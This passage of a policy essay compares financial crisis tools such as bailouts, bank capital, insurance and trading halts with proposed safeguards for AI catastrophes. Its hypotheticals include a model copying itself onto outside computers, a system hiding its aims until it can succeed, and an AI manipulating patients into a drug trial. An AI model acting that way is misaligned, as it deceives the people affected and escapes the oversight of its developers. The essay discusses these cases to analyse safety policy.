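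Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, shows how lending and bailout mix. Its clients withdrew 184 billion Swiss francs between the start of 2022 and the end of March 2023. The Swiss authorities then pushed it into a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs. The central bank made up to 200 billion francs of liquidity available. The federal government guaranteed half of that and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. It ended the guarantees later that year without losing anything on them.

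Judged by its cost to taxpayers, this was a success, though an improvised one. The government used emergency law instead of the procedure it had prepared for failing banks. It wiped out the holders of one class of bonds while shareholders, who normally lose first, received something. In October 2025 a Swiss court revoked the order to wipe out the bonds, and an appeal is pending. More than two years after the rescue, the parties were still arguing over who should bear the loss, and they had time to do so because the payments system had kept running.

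### Rescuing an AI company is a different thing

The obvious candidate for an AI counterpart to emergency lending is a government rescue of an AI company, which Americans have argued about since November 2025. That month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then retreated after a public outcry. Weeks later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, warned that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession." *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, recounts both episodes and argues against any rescue.

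The argument reached Congress in October 2026, when two House Democrats proposed a nonbinding resolution against bailing out AI firms and their lenders, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). The text Casar (2026) submitted says Congress must support "all harmed Americans instead." The harm is the kind that followed 2008, such as lost jobs, homes and savings. In November President Trump helped bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, less than two weeks after the board had removed him. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) traced the push to fear for the economy. This was pressure on a board, not a loan, but *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent that day.

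Both sides of this dispute are talking about a financial crisis that happens to start in the AI industry. When a bank fails, the failure itself harms depositors, who lose access to their money, and borrowers, who lose their credit. Saving the bank prevents that harm. In an AI catastrophe, the harm comes from something a system did or helped someone do. If a model has helped a terrorist group make a pathogen, the model's developer may not need a loan, and a loan that keeps it in business does nothing for the people who are infected.

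Bhardwaj, in *If the AI bubble does burst*, raises a harder case. If hospitals, schools and banks come to rely on one AI company, its collapse would interrupt essential services, as a bank's would, so a rescue would prevent real harm. The Open Markets Institute answers that tech companies can go through ordinary bankruptcy, in which a court holds creditors off while the business restructures. Large banks can't do this easily, because the court would freeze other people's money for months. This answer is persuasive for most AI firms today, but less so for a firm whose customers couldn't quickly switch suppliers. Even then, emergency money would only keep a useful system running, and would do nothing about a system that causes damage while it works.

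Emergency money could still help the victims of an AI catastrophe. If an AI-assisted attack shut down payments for two weeks, many sound businesses couldn't pay wages, and central banks could keep those businesses going by lending through commercial banks. Governments did something similar during Covid-19. The US Paycheck Protection Program, for example, gave small firms forgivable loans to cover costs such as payroll and rent. The loans kept firms in business until customers came back, but they had no effect on the virus.

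### What defenders could hold in reserve

A closer counterpart would supply whatever is scarce in the emergency, such as software fixes, medicine, or computing power for the people trying to stop an attack. Mehta has sketched an organisation that could direct this kind of help. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would sort them by severity and pass them to standing groups of defenders, with separate groups for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical threats, for loss of control, and for theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a prepared plan, so nobody would have to work out during the emergency who was responsible.

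The proposal is for a voluntary pilot, and Mehta acknowledges that neither of the US agencies it would rely on has the power to require reports. The proposal would fix a weakness of the 2008 response, when officials improvised. But a central bank with a plan can also create all the money the plan calls for, whereas the defenders would have to find their supplies.

Software patches come closest to emergency lending, because once engineers have written a fix, they can copy it to millions of machines for almost nothing, much as a central bank can credit any number of accounts. But somebody has to understand the flaw first, and the owners of the machines then have to install the fix, including owners of old hospital equipment that they can't easily take out of service. Rushing out a fix can also cause harm. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about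 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them for days, and the Open Markets Institute cites it as an example of how fragile concentrated systems can be. A central bank that lends too freely may lose money or feed inflation, but its loan doesn't shut down the borrower the way a faulty update can disable the computers it was meant to protect.

Rapid patching would help most with the mildest grade of catastrophe, where the harm is large but recovery follows. It could also save lives in a graver attack, such as one on hospitals or water systems, if the fix arrived while the attack was still spreading. It can't retrieve stolen data or copied model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

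Medical stockpiles address the middle grade, mass-casualty harm. Masks and protective suits work against many pathogens, including new ones, so a government can buy them before it knows the threat. Vaccines and drugs are usually more specific, and an attacker could choose or design a pathogen that the stored ones don't treat. Defenders would then need a new product, and delay matters far more here than it does for a loan. If infections double every five days and a new treatment takes 60 days to produce, 1,000 infections would grow to about 4 million in that time if nothing else slowed the spread. Masks and isolation could slow it a great deal, which is a good reason to stockpile the general equipment first.

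A stockpile is also finite, so it is more like a bank than a central bank. If a country holds treatment for 10 million people and residents expect 30 million to need it, those who can will try to get theirs early, whether or not they are ill. The government then faces a run like the one in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and it can't stop the run by promising everyone a dose because it doesn't have enough. Rationing helps the treatment reach the right people but doesn't increase the supply.

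Computing power is the most flexible of the three reserves. A government could pay data centres for the right to take over part of their capacity in an emergency. Defenders could use it to search for software flaws, trace an intrusion or screen possible drugs, and could move it between tasks within hours. But nobody can create more of it that quickly, because building a data centre takes far longer than most emergencies would last. Attackers may also already control a good deal of computing power. And extra computing power speeds up only the parts of a response that depend on calculation, so a drug found faster would still need to be tested in a laboratory and made in a factory.

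Reserved computing power looks worth having for the mildest grade of emergency, and it might shorten one stage of the response to an engineered epidemic. Its value is more doubtful if a company loses control of an AI system. Defenders would probably want to run advanced models on the reserved machines, and those models might share the fault that caused the emergency. Defenders might also need help from the company that lost control.

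All three reserves could stop a small event from growing into an irreversible one. If a model began copying itself onto outside computers, for example, a quick patch might close the route it was using. None of the reserves would help after extinction or a permanent loss of control. A lender of last resort, by contrast, is most useful after a run has started. A run depends largely on what people expect one another to do, and a credible lender can change those expectations in an afternoon by announcing that it will lend, whereas an announcement has no effect on a virus or stolen model weights.

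### Whether having no rescuer makes developers careful

The lack of a rescuer could be an advantage. Cochrane and Seru blame rescues for much of the risk that makes further rescues necessary. Creditors who expect the government to protect them have little reason to look for safe borrowers, and companies then have less reason to be safe. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Cochrane and Seru trace the cycle of crisis, rescue and reform back at least to 1907. They compare it to a town that builds a great firehouse, and whose residents then start storing gasoline in their basements and neglecting their own extinguishers.

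On this reasoning, AI developers should be more careful than bankers. Governments constantly say they won't rescue banks, and banks have learned not to believe them. Danielsson explains that once a crisis has begun, a rescue costs society less than a collapse, so governments find it very difficult to refuse. When a government says it can't undo an engineered pandemic, developers know this is true, whereas no banking regulator has ever been able to make a refusal to rescue banks as believable.

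The threat of a loss makes people careful only if they would bear it. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Imagine a developer worth $500 billion that can earn $20 billion by releasing a model, with a 1 in 100 chance that the release causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society's expected net loss is $80 billion. But the owners can lose at most their $500 billion, so their expected loss is only $5 billion and the release looks profitable to them. This holds without any bailout. If the owners expected one, they would ignore even the $5 billion, so ruling out a bailout makes them take into account at most $5 billion of the expected damage.

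*No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) suggests that AI investors may be assuming a rescue like that of 2008, and Senator Schiff wants Congress to rule it out. If investors do assume this, they may count on the government to cover financial losses, even though nobody can repair the worst physical ones. Cochrane and Seru consider the worst outcome to be one in which everyone expects a bailout but the government can't provide it.

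Limited liability matters less in the gravest cases, because executives and shareholders would die in an extinction like everyone else. That gives them a personal reason to avoid it that bank rescues never gave bankers. Competition weakens this reason. Suppose four developers each create a separate 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year. If one stops, the yearly risk for everybody, including its own staff, falls from about 4 percent to about 3 percent, but that developer gives up its business. A developer could care sincerely about survival and still carry on, particularly if it thinks its rivals are less careful.

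The public argument of September 2026 fits this description. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" and said of them, "They can slow down any time they want to." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called on AI companies to slow down, but said that coordinating this worldwide and making it binding would need the US government's support. Bessent suspected the companies of wanting to escape responsibility, and he may have been partly right. Even so, executives who had no promise of rescue were warning of grave danger and still did not think that slowing down alone was enough.

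Cochrane and Seru's argument holds for harms that a developer is rich enough to pay for. A company that expects to cover the full cost of a faulty medical system has good reason to test it, and a government promise to pay instead would weaken that reason. Their firehouse example is also a fair warning about defensive reserves, though governments probably need that warning more than developers do. A developer already bears so little of the cost of an epidemic that a stock of masks would hardly make it less careful. A government, however, might treat the stockpile as a reason to permit a release that it would otherwise have stopped.

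## Capital, insurance and liability

Nobody could undo the worst AI failures, so it matters more whether someone can pay for them in advance. Banks do this mainly by funding part of their lending with their owners' money, which takes the first losses, and by paying premiums into a common fund that protects depositors if a bank fails anyway.

### How banks pay in advance

A bank's capital buffer is its owners' money. *Failing Banks* (2025) describes how the first Basel accord, in 1988, set a minimum buffer of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. The weights reflect that some assets are more likely to lose value than others. A loan to a rich country's government was weighted at zero, a home mortgage at half its value and an ordinary business loan at its full value.

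Suppose a bank holds 100 of each. Its assets are 300, but its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = 150, so it needs capital of 12. If it holds exactly that much and the business loans lose 10, its capital falls to 2 and depositors lose nothing. If the bank instead swaps its government bonds for more business loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to 250 and it needs capital of 20.

After 2008, Basel III raised the minimum for Tier 1 capital, the best-quality kind, from 4 to 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, according to *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013). Basel III also added a countercyclical buffer, which regulators can raise when lending grows unusually fast and release in a downturn so that banks can take losses and keep lending.

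Deposit insurance protects depositors when a bank's capital runs out. American banks pay premiums into a fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays a failed bank's depositors up to a limit. Riskier banks pay higher premiums. The fund can stay solvent because few banks fail in a normal year and premiums from the remaining banks refill it.

Capital requirements, insurance and liability need losses that can be measured in money. If a bank writes off a loan of 10, its capital falls by 10, and raising 10 of new capital replaces the loss. They also need accounts that an auditor can check against contracts and payments. Market prices help too, because regulators can see when investors who doubt a bank sell its shares or demand more collateral, as Bear Stearns's lenders did in 2008.

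### Basel III for AI developers

The clearinghouse and defender groups described earlier make up half of Mehta's proposal. The other half adapts six mechanisms from Basel III to the AI models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. The most capable versions usually appear in internal use first, and little law applies there.

| In banking | Proposed counterpart for AI | What exists already |
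|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets | More testing, auditing and restriction for riskier deployments | No full equivalent |
| Stricter rules for the largest banks | A "systemically important" tier of AI developers | The EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows | No equivalent |
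| Public disclosure of risks | Publication of computing use, safety-test results and incident counts | Parts of the EU AI Act, and voluntary reports |
| Plans for winding down a failed bank | Plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model | Some developers' earlier commitments to pause |
| Technical experts inside central banks | A government unit that can check developers' claims | The UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies in the US and EU |

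Risk-weighted assets become Effective Compute-at-Risk, an estimate of how far the damage could spread if a model pursued the wrong aims:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, measured in floating-point operations. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, with 1 for the most widely deployed model. Mehta sets a small minimum for R above a certain level of capability, because a completely isolated model would otherwise score zero however capable it was.

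Mehta's worked example is a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and can work on long tasks but cannot deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. It has few users but writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so R is 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, and the true values could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses those instead, which gives about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in his illustration starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it because of the developer's secrecy. Penalizing secrecy in this way is probably the best idea in the scheme.

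Cumulative Red-Team Hours is one of two further measures that determine how much the developer must do. It counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults, weighted by each tester's independence and access. The developer's own team worked 1,200 hours with full access, but its low independence reduces these to 360. A contractor's 400 hours count as 196. A government institute's 80 hours count as only 32 because the institute, though fully independent, can't see inside the model. Together, the 1,680 hours worked count as 588, short of the required 1,000.

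The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long, unfamiliar tasks. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so its developer would have to isolate it from most networks, cut its link to the software pipeline until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and arrange more outside testing. All the thresholds are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from a pilot.

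For the countercyclical buffer, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index. Its main input is how fast the combined ECAR of the leading developers' models has been rising, measured over weeks or a few quarters. Its other inputs are models that cross preset danger thresholds and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Bank regulators consult a similar figure, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its usual level. Neither figure sets the buffer automatically. The authority would have to consider the index and explain its decision publicly.

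ECAR's definition causes a problem here because A and R score each model relative to the current leader. If a developer builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the new system scores 1, just as the old leader did. The old leader drops to about 0.5 although it is as dangerous as ever, so the combined total could fall during a surge. The index's other two inputs might reflect the surge, but a fixed scale for autonomy would still be closer to bank risk weights, since a loan doesn't become safer when another bank makes a worse one.

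### Whether a safety buffer absorbs losses

Mehta names four places where the comparison breaks:

- AI capability is not a conserved quantity like money, which is why it has no balance sheet to audit.
- No market continually reprices a developer's risk.
- AI capabilities change in weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, which leaves supervisors less time to judge.
- No lender of last resort stands behind the buffers if they fail.

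If an AI developer were listed on the stock market, its share price would reflect only part of the risk it creates. The price would reflect doubts about the developer's profits, but it can't fall below zero, so it can't reflect harm to outsiders beyond what the company is worth.

He also considers a harsher objection, that the measures are estimates built on other estimates, and that their ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking rigorous. He answers that he transfers the "function, not form" of Basel's tools, and that pilot exercises would test the measures and could refute them. This is a reasonable defence of the disclosure rules and the tiers, since a government can learn a lot from standard reports before it knows exactly how red-team hours relate to danger. It works less well for the buffers, because the main function of a capital buffer is to absorb losses, which the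 proposed buffers don't do.

Bank capital makes failure less likely, since owners with more at stake tend to take more care, and it helps pay for the losses when a bank fails anyway. AI buffers such as testing and network isolation can make a failure less likely or limit how far it spreads, but they provide no money to compensate outsiders who are harmed.

Capital also covers losses from any cause. The bank with capital of 12 could use it for bad mortgages, fraud or a flood at its head office, so the capital would help even if the regulator had worried about the wrong danger. Testing protects only against the faults that testers might find. Misjudging where the risk lies therefore does more harm in AI than in banking, and it is also more likely, given how little anyone can measure. The controls may still be worth having as safety rules that tighten with risk.

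### When the harm exceeds what the firm is worth

Without a reserve, victims would have to sue, and the prospect of paying damages should make developers careful. Limited liability weakens that prospect, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion developer, and also distorts how much a firm spends on safety.

Suppose a firm worth 100 runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 100 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only 1 because it can lose no more than it has. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. A safety measure that cost 10 and halved the risk would save society 50 but save the firm only 0.5, so the firm would not pay for it. A measure that cut the harm from 10,000 to 200 at the same probability would be worth nothing to the firm, because it would go bankrupt either way.

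In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using existing legal tools to fill a gap in American law. Victims must usually prove that a developer neglected some reasonable precaution, and courts don't count "not building the system" as one. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if it knew the tests were inadequate. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Courts already apply it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

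Even under strict liability, a firm worth 100 can't pay damages of 10,000. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, struggles to recruit patients honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The harm is small enough for the developer to compensate, but it shows that the system deceives people in ways its makers never intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far worse. The court would make the developer pay for that larger risk as well as for the patients' losses.

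According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe that causes 10,000 in harm, each near miss should carry 10 in extra damages. A firm worth 100 can pay that, and if the near misses continue, it will have to fix the fault or stop. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each should carry 1,000, but a court can collect at most 100 from the same firm. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks in the second case.

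The proposal depends on how often dangerous systems reveal themselves early, which nobody knows. It looks more promising for misuse, where clumsy criminals are likely to come before competent ones, than for loss of control, where a system that concealed its aims until it could succeed would produce no near misses. Weil raises this possibility himself.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the larger risk would be erratic. Developers might then decide that spending on good lawyers is safer than spending on safety research. Weil concedes much of the legal point in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law-review article. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and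 no court has based them on harm that never happened, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route. In the discussion below the summary, he also agrees that developers might learn to prevent near misses without making catastrophes less likely. His formula would therefore give most weight to small harms whose prevention also reduces the large risk.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Legislators could also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, as Weil's summary recommends. Suppose the firm worth 100 must buy cover of 1,000. A fair premium for a 1 percent risk is 10 a year, so halving the risk saves the firm 5 a year. That is still less than the safety measure costs, but ten times what the firm saved without insurance. The insurer can also refuse to sell a policy, which stops the release. Trout (2024), in *Liability and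 Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to partly regulate developers in this way, as he thinks they did for nuclear power, but does not expect them to replace regulation.

Insurance can cover AI risk only if insurers are willing to sell it. Under the traditional criteria that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies to AI, an insurable loss should happen by chance and have a known maximum. Criminal misuse of a model is deliberate, and the worst AI losses have no known maximum.

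Insurance also works best when losses are mostly independent of one another. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, an insurer covering all of them pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If every hospital uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. The AI market looks more like the second case. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 80 percent of business deployments depend on three model providers.

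Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, and most of the new risk fell under policies that insurers had written without considering AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that policies neither mentioned nor excluded the risk. Insurers had charged nothing for that risk. Meanwhile, the worst claims had grown from a dispute over a refund policy invented by a chatbot to lawsuits over deaths.

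Insurers responded mainly by withdrawing cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, let them exclude generative AI from general business liability insurance starting in January 2026. Large insurers such as WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial filed their own exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80 percent of such forms. A few specialist insurers instead sold policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million.

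Insurers continued to withdraw from AI risks through the year. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers preparing for more exclusions. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported a split market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and most customers had not checked theirs. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a market for AI cover. A business that can't insure an AI system may well decide not to use it, so the insurers' retreat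 restrains AI somewhat, but it restrains ordinary users more than the developers of the riskiest models.

AI developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. In its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with strain, but regard losses above about $50 billion as almost uninsurable. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so the paper's forecast of policies worth billions by 2030 may be optimistic. Its low estimate of what the whole private market could cover is easier to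 believe, although insurers would also benefit from a government guarantee for losses above that limit.

### The state as insurer

The usual precedent for such a guarantee is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up layered cover for American nuclear accidents. Private insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million. The nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, whichever operator caused the accident. The government stands behind the rest, and the act caps the operators' liability.

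Trout and colleagues credit the Price-Anderson Act with giving insurers and electricity companies the confidence to enter the nuclear industry. Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing accidents, and he blames the act, together with later safety rules, for almost entirely stifling nuclear power. These judgements are partly compatible, since the act could have helped the early plants and the later rules could have stopped new ones. The government's pricing is a clearer weakness. Trout points out that the government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators who took more care did not pay less.

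A shared layer of coverage for AI could price risk better. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would have AI firms jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier firms owing a larger share, following the FDIC's method for banks. This would give each firm a reason to watch the others, but it wouldn't raise enough money for the largest harms. For example, five firms worth 100 each could pay at most 500 toward a harm of 10,000. Weil made the same point to a reader who suggested joint liability, estimating that it would raise the maximum payment less than tenfold.

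The nuclear layers are also small next to the harms people fear from AI. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, more than 700 times the first two layers combined. A reactor also stays in one place with a known amount of fuel, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy it.

Trout would make the state the insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance for the coverage. He argues that the state already carries the risk without charging for it, because governments can't credibly refuse a rescue, as banks have learned. Developers would pay a fee based on the estimated risk for each training run above a set amount of computation.

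The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay more for answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most if respondents expect most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and surveying mainly independent experts. The fees would help pay for safety research.

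In the running example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be 100, the firm's entire worth. Halving the risk would save the firm 50, so it would spend 10 on the safety measure, provided the experts knew about the measure and believed it worked. But if the experts put the risk at 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent, the fee would be only 10. Halving the risk would then save only 5, and the firm would again refuse to spend 10. The earlier doubts about expert surveys of extinction risk apply here too, because the scoring method rewards honesty but can't supply knowledge that none of the experts have.

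### Which catastrophes money can cover

Money can cover most of the losses from the mildest grade of catastrophe, in which large harm is followed by recovery. If an AI-assisted attack on payment systems cost $20 billion, the developer, insurers and an industry pool could together pay for much of it. If it cost $200 billion, the government would have to pay most of the bill, which it could do by borrowing. It would help to agree beforehand on how much each party would pay. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and Trout and colleagues describe how this grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in.

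After a mass-casualty disaster, money can pay for treatment, replace lost income and support bereaved families. A loss on the scale of Covid-19 equals about a third of annual American output, so only governments could pay for it, probably over many years. Fees and damages would do more good by changing what developers do before a disaster than by compensating victims afterward.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, and Trout acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people might survive but have no court able to enforce their claims. A government could still charge developers for these risks in advance, but the charge would be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium. Its effect would depend on a risk estimate that nobody could correct after a catastrophe, whereas regulators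 raised banks' capital requirements after the 2008 crisis.

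## Halting, reversing and winding down

Capital and insurance cover losses after they happen. Financial authorities can also stop some failures in progress and sometimes cancel part of what has already happened, though the power to cancel is more limited than it sounds.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares were already down on worries about Greece, and a large mutual fund company wanted protection against a further fall. At 2:32 New York time, it set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling it offsets losses on shares. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.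 The program therefore sold faster when trading increased, even when the trading was itself a sign of panic.

Professional traders normally buy at such moments and resell soon afterwards. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction to find a price. The price steadied and began to rise even though nobody had stopped the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

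Shares took slightly longer to start recovering. Schapiro (2010), as chair of the SEC, the US securities regulator, gave the Senate a chronology in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. The Dow Jones share index was down 3.9 percent on the day at 2:42 and 9.2 percent at 2:47. It then regained almost all of that five-minute loss in about a minute and a half. One stock opened above $40, traded at one cent and closed above $40. By 3:08 most prices were back near normal. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide trading halt that regulators had introduced after the 1987 crash.

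The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so a pause there stops all trading in it, but shares trade on many exchanges. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling stocks that day to look for buyers, other exchanges carried on at full speed and took some of the orders. Schapiro described a dispute over whether the slowdown had attracted buyers or driven them away. In June the SEC required all the exchanges to pause trading in an S&P 500 stock if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes.

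### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

Prices had recovered, but anyone who had sold at the bottom still had the loss. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and ordinary investors had made over 20,000 trades in 326 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

The exchanges used their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, which let an exchange cancel a trade if its price is far enough from a reference price, usually the last sale. For events involving five or more stocks, they could have cancelled trades from 10 percent away, but they also had discretion to set a higher threshold. They chose 60 percent, and in an order the SEC (2010) criticised the unclear way they arrived at that figure. Suppose an automatic order sold an investor's $40 share in the middle of the crash. If it sold for $15, which is 62.5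 percent below $40, the investor got the share back, but if it sold for $17, which is 57.5 percent below, the trade stood and the investor was $23 poorer.

The SEC replaced much of this discretion with fixed thresholds of 30 percent for events involving 20 or more stocks and 10 percent for those involving five to 19. Some commenters objected to cancelling trades at all and wanted exchanges to let them stand at a corrected price. If a trader had bought a share near the bottom and sold a matching future to lock in the gain, cancelling the purchase would leave the trader with only the sale, which would lose money as prices rose. Even with perfect records, undoing one transaction can hurt someone who has relied on it in another.

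### Knight Capital

A failure at Knight Capital, a firm that executed share orders for brokers, tested the new rules on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software incorrectly, which set off a defective function that its engineers had left in the system years before. The system could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company's first figure for the loss, reported the next day, was $440 million, or about $10 million a minute (Popper, 2012). The SEC (2013) later put the loss at more than $460 million.

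The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening price, Daily Maverick reported. Knight's software had disrupted trading in about 140 stocks, and Knight had to keep what it had bought in the others. The rules of 2010 gave exchanges some extra freedom to cancel trades after a fault in their own systems, but explicitly not after a fault in a customer's. This seems right, because the people who traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and a firm that could cancel its mistakes would have less reason to test its software. Knight's loss was also mostly a transfer to whoever had taken the other side of its trades. Investors put $400 million into the company within a week, and it merged with a rival the following year.

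Knight had a chance to prevent the failure. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that the firm had no adequate written procedures for responding to such incidents. A market-wide halt would not have helped, because circuit breakers respond to prices and the S&P 500 ended the day only 0.3 percent lower. They can miss a fault in one firm's machines. A kill switch, which cuts off a single participant, could have ended the failure within minutes.

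### The halts of March 2020

After the flash crash, regulators also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole stock market. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now halts all American share trading for 15 minutes, unless the trading day is nearly over. A 13 percent fall halts it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the 7 percent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors took in how much damage Covid-19 would do.

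On the first three of those days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. This doesn't prove that the halts failed, since nobody knows how far the index would have fallen without them. But investors in March 2020 had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so there were no faulty trades to cancel. The halts gave people time to think and to find cash, but the market began to recover only after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced the bond purchases described earlier. A pause is most useful when prices fall because of passing confusion, as in 2010, or when somebody can use the time to deal with the cause of the fall.

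### Closing a bank without closing its services

Authorities may have very little time to act. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March, although they normally prefer to close banks after business hours on a Friday.

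Regulators can act quickly when a bank fails only because the procedure already exists. This procedure, called resolution, is the orderly winding down or transfer of the bank under a prepared plan. For a small American bank, the FDIC looks for a buyer in secret, closes the bank on Friday evening and gives the buyer the deposits and the better loans. The branches reopen on Monday under another name. The shareholders lose their money, and the FDIC sells the remaining assets over the following months or years.

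If one of the largest banks fails, no buyer may be big enough to take it over, so since 2008 regulators have required these banks to write plans for their own failure. A plan lists the services the economy can't do without, the subsidiaries that provide them, and the staff, software and cash each subsidiary needs to keep running. The banks must also issue bonds that can absorb losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 70, such bonds of 20 and owners' money of 10. If it loses 15, the owners lose their 10 and the bondholders lose 5. The authorities turn the other 15 of bonds into new shares, and the bank opens the next morning with assets of 85 and deposits still worth 70.

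No government has yet put one of the world's largest banks through resolution, and the Swiss authorities set aside their prepared resolution plan when Credit Suisse failed. But resolution has a sensible aim, which is to keep necessary services running even if the firm disappears.

### What makes reversal possible

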